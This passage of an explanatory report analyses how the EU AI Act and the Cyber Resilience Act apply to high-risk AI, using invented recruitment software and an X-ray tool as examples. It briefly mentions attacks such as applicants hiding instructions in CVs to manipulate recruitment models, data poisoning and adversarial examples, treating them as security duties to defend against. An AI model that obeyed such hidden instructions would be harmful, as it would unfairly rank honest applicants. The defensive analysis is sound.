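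Part I requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Read strictly, the requirement would ban most software built on language models, because no known fix fully removes their susceptibility to hidden instructions. The annex partly avoids this result by applying its specific requirements only "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment. A provider should still be ready to explain why a known weakness is not exploitable in its product.

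Part I's general requirement for an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" is a better basis for covering poisoning and adversarial examples. Recital 51 says the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The European Commission's *Recital 77*, from the AI Act, has the same wording. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks* also says attackers can exploit training data and trained models.

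Recitals are not binding on their own, but the third condition in Article 12(1) is. Article 15(5) requires measures against poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, so a provider that has ignored these attacks cannot show that it has reached the level Article 15 requires. The shortcut therefore covers these attacks only if the provider has dealt with them, and meeting the specific items in Annex I is not enough.

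The shortcut therefore saves a provider from preparing a second set of documents, but it saves hardly any security work. The declaration of conformity is a short form with the product's name, the standards applied and a signature, so the evidence has to be in the technical documentation. For the AI-specific part of that evidence, a provider could use the draft standard prEN 18282, which deals with the attacks that Annex I omits.

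#### What the shortcut leaves out

Article 12(1) applies "without prejudice" to the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so a provider that uses the shortcut must still prevent feedback loops and keep performance consistent as the data change.

Article 9 of the AI Act still applies too. The Cyber Resilience Act defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and its risk assessment requirement mentions the health and safety of users. Recruitment software can do the most harm to applicants, who are not its users in the ordinary sense. The manufacturer may include its cybersecurity assessment in the risk assessment that another law requires. It should do so here, because the Article 9 process has to include the effect on applicants.

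#### Duties that go beyond the AI Act

In some respects the Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free open-source software. A provider that downloads an open model must therefore check it, even without a written agreement from the model's developer.

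Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and send an early warning within 24 hours. If a provider of recruitment AI finds that applicants are hiding instructions in their CVs to get onto shortlists, it may have to send such a warning. It is unclear from the definitions whether a manipulated CV counts as a malicious exploit of a flaw in the product, which would trigger the duty.

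The law also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from functional updates, where technically feasible. A programmer can often correct a faulty login page without changing anything else, but retraining a model to resist hidden instructions may also change how it ranks honest applicants, which would make the security update a functional update too. The provider then has to test the new model's accuracy and fairness before release, even though the law requires repairs without delay. A filter outside the model may be a better temporary repair because the provider can install it without retraining.

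### The narrower notion of a safety component

The July amendment also affects which AI components of regulated products count as high-risk. Under the amended definition in Article 3(14), a component can qualify if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

Article 6(1a) then excludes systems with aims unrelated to safety, and Article 6(1b) brings back those whose failure would be dangerous. A lift shows how the rules work together:

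- A program that groups passengers by floor to shorten waiting times is not a safety component.
- A camera system that keeps the doors open when somebody is in the way is one, because preventing injury is its purpose.
- A program that schedules brake maintenance to save money has an economic purpose, but it is a safety component if a wrong schedule would leave the lift with worn brakes.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower. That is true of the first way to qualify, since a provider can now point to a stated purpose unrelated to safety. But the second way was already in the Act and remains, so the overall change is smaller than Article 6(1a) alone suggests. The change most helps providers whose systems could not plausibly hurt anybody and who previously had to worry about an undefined term.

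The words "failure or malfunctioning" could still cause disputes. A model that overlooks one obstructed door in 50 may be working as its developer expected, so an engineer might not call that a malfunction. If a provider could rely on this argument, an inaccurate system would fall outside the rules more easily than an accurate one that occasionally breaks down. The sensible reading is that a dangerous wrong output is a failure, whether it comes from a fault, the model's ordinary errors or an attacker.

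Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the assessment condition of the product route if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. None of these changes helps the provider of the X-ray tool, because the tool is itself a medical device and not a component of one. They could help the maker of a scanner that uses AI only to save electricity.

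### Removing duplicate requirements

New Article 2(13), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for products in Section A by delegated act. The product's own law must provide equal or higher protection, and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall protection. The Commission has to adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, and the Parliament or the Council can block them.

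For medical devices, the best candidate for limitation is the part of Article 9 that deals with health and safety, since the device rules already require almost the same process. The Commission would find it harder to justify limiting Article 9 as a whole, because the device rules do not require manufacturers to manage risks to fundamental rights in general. It would also struggle to justify limiting the training data duties in Article 10 or the measures against poisoning in Article 15(5). MDCG's statement that the device regulations do not explicitly address AI-specific risks is evidence against treating them as equivalent to the AI Act.

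Companies had pressed for relief from overlapping rules, and the legislators cited stakeholder consultations and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Orrick calls the outcome a "sector-specific compromise". In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, but the July amendment left them in Section A. Civil society groups criticized the Commission's wider package of digital reforms in November 2025 as a retreat from fundamental rights. Their criticism predates the final wording on safety components and machinery, so it does not show whether these particular changes lower protection. The omission of supplier and deployer duties from the machinery list is a more concrete reason for concern.

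The amendment is also meant to reduce duplication through standards. Article 40(2) now requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their product. It sets no deadline for those documents.

Medical device providers cannot yet know which duties the Commission will remove, and they will have only a year between the deadline for the delegated acts and the start of their obligations in August 2028. They can prepare by labelling each entry in their combined risk file with the laws that require it. If the Commission then limits a duty, they can see which entries the device rules still require and which they may drop.

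## Who checks a provider's risk management, and against which standards?

Both the invented recruitment software and the X-ray tool go through a conformity assessment before release. An outside body must examine the X-ray tool before it can go on sale, but nobody outside the company has to read the recruitment software's risk file before employers start to use it. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and only one of them had legal effect by early December 2026.

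### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Under the Act's internal control procedure, the provider checks that its own quality management system complies with Article 17. It also uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 15, and checks that development and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

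Alternatively, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, can assess the system. It can examine the training and test data, so it could check the labels if it suspected poisoning. It can also ask for further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the model before applying again.

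The applicable procedure often depends on whether the provider has used harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Using common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if standards are missing or inadequate, has the same effect.

| Invented system | Who assesses it | If the standards are missing |
|---|---|---|
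| Recruitment software | The provider | The provider still assesses it |
| Face recognition system with an Annex III use | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | A notified body must assess it |
| X-ray tool | A notified body, under the medical device rules | The notified body judges compliance without them |
| Toy with an AI safety component | The manufacturer may do so, if it has applied standards covering both the toy rules and the AI Act's requirements | A notified body must assess it |

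The last two rows follow from Article 43(3), which the European Union rewrote in July 2026. AI in products under Section A of Annex I goes through the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Under the new text, the assessment must also cover the quality management system. The new text also confirms that adding an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body if the product's own law offers a choice. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product procedure applies. The X-ray tool would therefore follow the device procedure even if it also counted as emergency triage.

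The amendment also lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts assess the AI in them, provided that the bodies have passed certain checks of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements for such products take effect. The article sets only the deadline for applying. A device manufacturer would be wise to ask its notified body early whether it has applied.

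### What authorities can demand, and what they can fine

After a system's release, national market surveillance authorities take over the checks. On a reasoned request, a provider must give them everything they need to judge conformity, including the logs under its control. Under Article 74 of the Act as adopted in 2024, an authority can get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data where its work requires it. It can see the source code only if that is necessary to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

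The EU's general market surveillance rules also allow authorities to inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Buying samples may be the most useful power for checking resistance to attacks, because the authority can test the copy that customers receive instead of relying on the provider's report. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, but under the 2026 amendment they send their requests through the market surveillance authority.

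An authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, it can also require action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

The maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations, which include meeting Articles 9 and 15, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for a deficient risk management system, while a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. Member states set the detailed rules, and authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional.

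### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The European Commission's revised request for AI standards limits the presumption to requirements covered by the cited standards "or parts thereof", so each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. A provider that doesn't use the standards may still comply, but has to explain its own method in full.

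In February 2026, the European Commission described how standards are drafted and cited in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies. A technical committee, in this case JTC 21 of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text, and interested parties can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and decides whether to cite it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

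Following a standard that the standards bodies have published may be good engineering, but it creates no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites that standard.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee began writing standards for a law whose wording was still changing. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed that deadline too.

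In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found shortcomings in the detail of the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Two months later, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) told readers to expect delays and announced that drafts would go out for comment one after another over the summer. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity did not go out until May 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a meeting at which the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards. At the time, only the draft on quality management had reached the public enquiry.

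The Commission could have issued common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance. In July 2026 the legislators postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late.

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The quality management standard took roughly a year from public enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited in about May 2027, seven months before the requirements for Annex III uses apply. A second round of comments could take up most of those seven months.

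### Where each standard stands

Sources give two dates for EN 18286, the standard on quality management, because they refer to different events. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the national members approved it in June 2026. The standards bodies published it in July, and the Official Journal cited it in October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, effective 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Parliament's briefing gives October as the publication date, evidently referring to the citation.

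| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Draft |

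The legal effect of EN 18286 is much narrower than CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says the new standard "changes everything". Article 17 requires a provider to have organised procedures, including a risk management system, and EN 18286 supports a presumption that those procedures exist in the right form. The X-ray provider could meet the standard in full without gaining any presumption that its estimate of 5 serious harms a year is sound, or that its model withstands altered images.

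Standards work on robustness has made the least visible progress. Earlier plans put accuracy and robustness in one part of prEN 18229. In the list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the three parts of that draft now cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft on computer vision covers accuracy for only one kind of system, so it would not help a provider of recruitment software. The list also includes a planned checklist for AI risk management, but as a technical report, which gives no presumption of conformity.

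#### Two standards that do not fill the gap

ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, from design to end of life, and covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A provider can use it now as a list of sensible precautions. But the Commission addressed its request for high-risk AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, and has not cited EN 304 223 in the Official Journal for the AI Act. Although it is a European Standard, following it therefore does not necessarily satisfy Article 15(5).

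ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. The Commission decided that it could not serve for Article 17, because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own aims, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the earlier draft of the European standard, includes an annex relating it to ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company can still reuse its procedures for training staff or controlling documents, but its certificate does not show that it complies with Article 9.

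### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. The complaint matters for Article 9 because the drafters are deciding how much freedom a provider has to set its own limit on risk.

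The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise from industry, and that industry's companies will be the main users of the standards. It cited a committee questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. This figure may understate industry's share, because the "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which the complaint wanted them to disclose. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Neither side can therefore establish from public information how strong industry's influence is.

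Attending meetings also doesn't guarantee influence. According to slides on the trade unions' experience, which CEN and CENELEC (2026) published from a January event, only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies vote, and the unions do not have enough experts to send one to each of the 34. The slides describe the unions' formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

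Trade unions, consumers and small businesses also have some part in the standards work. The EU gives the trade unions' standards work an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, although both sums must cover all subjects, not just AI. ANEC has experts in all the committee's working groups. An organisation for small businesses leads the group that drafts the risk management standard.

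#### The Ombudsman's request

By April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had accepted that the Commission monitors the work closely but still had doubts about its openness. In her letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised a public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

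The Commission holds that a draft standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the ruling does not cover the papers behind the draft. It added that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This reading is defensible, but it means the public can see the reasoning behind a standard only after the important choices have been made, if at all. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they are not told who argued for each clause.

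The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public two days later. The suggestions are not binding, and for many of them the Commission can only encourage the standards bodies to act, because these bodies are private organisations with their own rules.

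### Standards that people have to buy

EN 18286, a CEN-CENELEC standard, is part of how the EU applies its law, but it is sold as a PDF. A job applicant who wants to know what the provider of the recruitment software should have done would have to pay for it. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, calls for easier public access to standards.

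Standards bodies have an interest in selling standards, because sales help pay for their work. But in *Public.Resource.Org*, a 2024 case about finished standards, the Court of Justice held that the public interest in access outweighs such interests where a standard forms part of EU law. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it must disclose such standards. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since it was cited. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity have not yet been cited.

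### Few numbers to check against

The Commission reviews standards using a checklist, under which the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. The draft standard on risk management is hard to reconcile with this, because two providers of identical X-ray tools could both follow it faithfully while one accepts 6 serious harms a year and the other accepts 12. If the Official Journal cited the draft as it stands, the presumption of conformity would probably cover the provider's procedure, and an authority could still dispute whether 12 serious harms a year is acceptable.

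A single limit would make little sense for a standard that has to cover X-rays, recruitment and exam marking. A numerical requirement for the quality of the evidence would be more practical. For example, a standard could set a maximum margin of error for a measured sensitivity without deciding what sensitivity is acceptable. That margin depends mainly on the number of test images, and an assessor could check it in minutes.

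### Providers that test their own defences

Self-assessment is least convincing for resistance to attacks. The provider of the recruitment software chooses which attacker to imitate, runs the attacks and decides what success rate is tolerable. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed that even honest developers can badly overestimate their own defences.

Sending every system to a notified body would not necessarily solve this. An outside assessor that ran the same old attacks would be just as falsely reassured, and few organisations have people who can devise new ones. Market surveillance can correct a poor self-assessment only after release, and legislators acknowledged that national authorities were late in starting. A provider can reduce the problem by paying independent testers who know the defences and by recording in the technical documentation which attacks succeeded, which would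 also let an authority repeat them.

### Costs, small firms and early trials

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates extra compliance costs of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. This figure warrants caution because it is a forecast for requirements that do not yet apply, and the cost of testing a model against skilled attackers could vary far more than this range suggests.

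Costs of this kind hardly depend on sales, so they weigh more on small firms. A cost of €40,400 would add €4,040 per customer for a recruitment system with 10 customers, and about €40 for one with 1,000. The 2026 amendment lets small firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. It also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system, previously available only to the very smallest. But the amendment keeps the level of protection the same, so a small provider still has to collect the same number of X-rays to show the same sensitivity.

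Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision, should produce better evidence about costs and methods. Spain started one before the Act's requirements applied and selected 12 high-risk systems for it. In December 2025 its AI supervision agency published guides drawing on that work, including separate ones on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The guides give providers practical advice on how to comply, but they don't measure how well companies did so or what they paid.

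The amendment gives the other member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year later than first planned. The requirements for Annex III uses begin four months after that, which is probably too little time for a provider to go through a sandbox and redesign its product. Authorities may not fine a participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith, but the participant remains liable for any damage its system causes during the trial.
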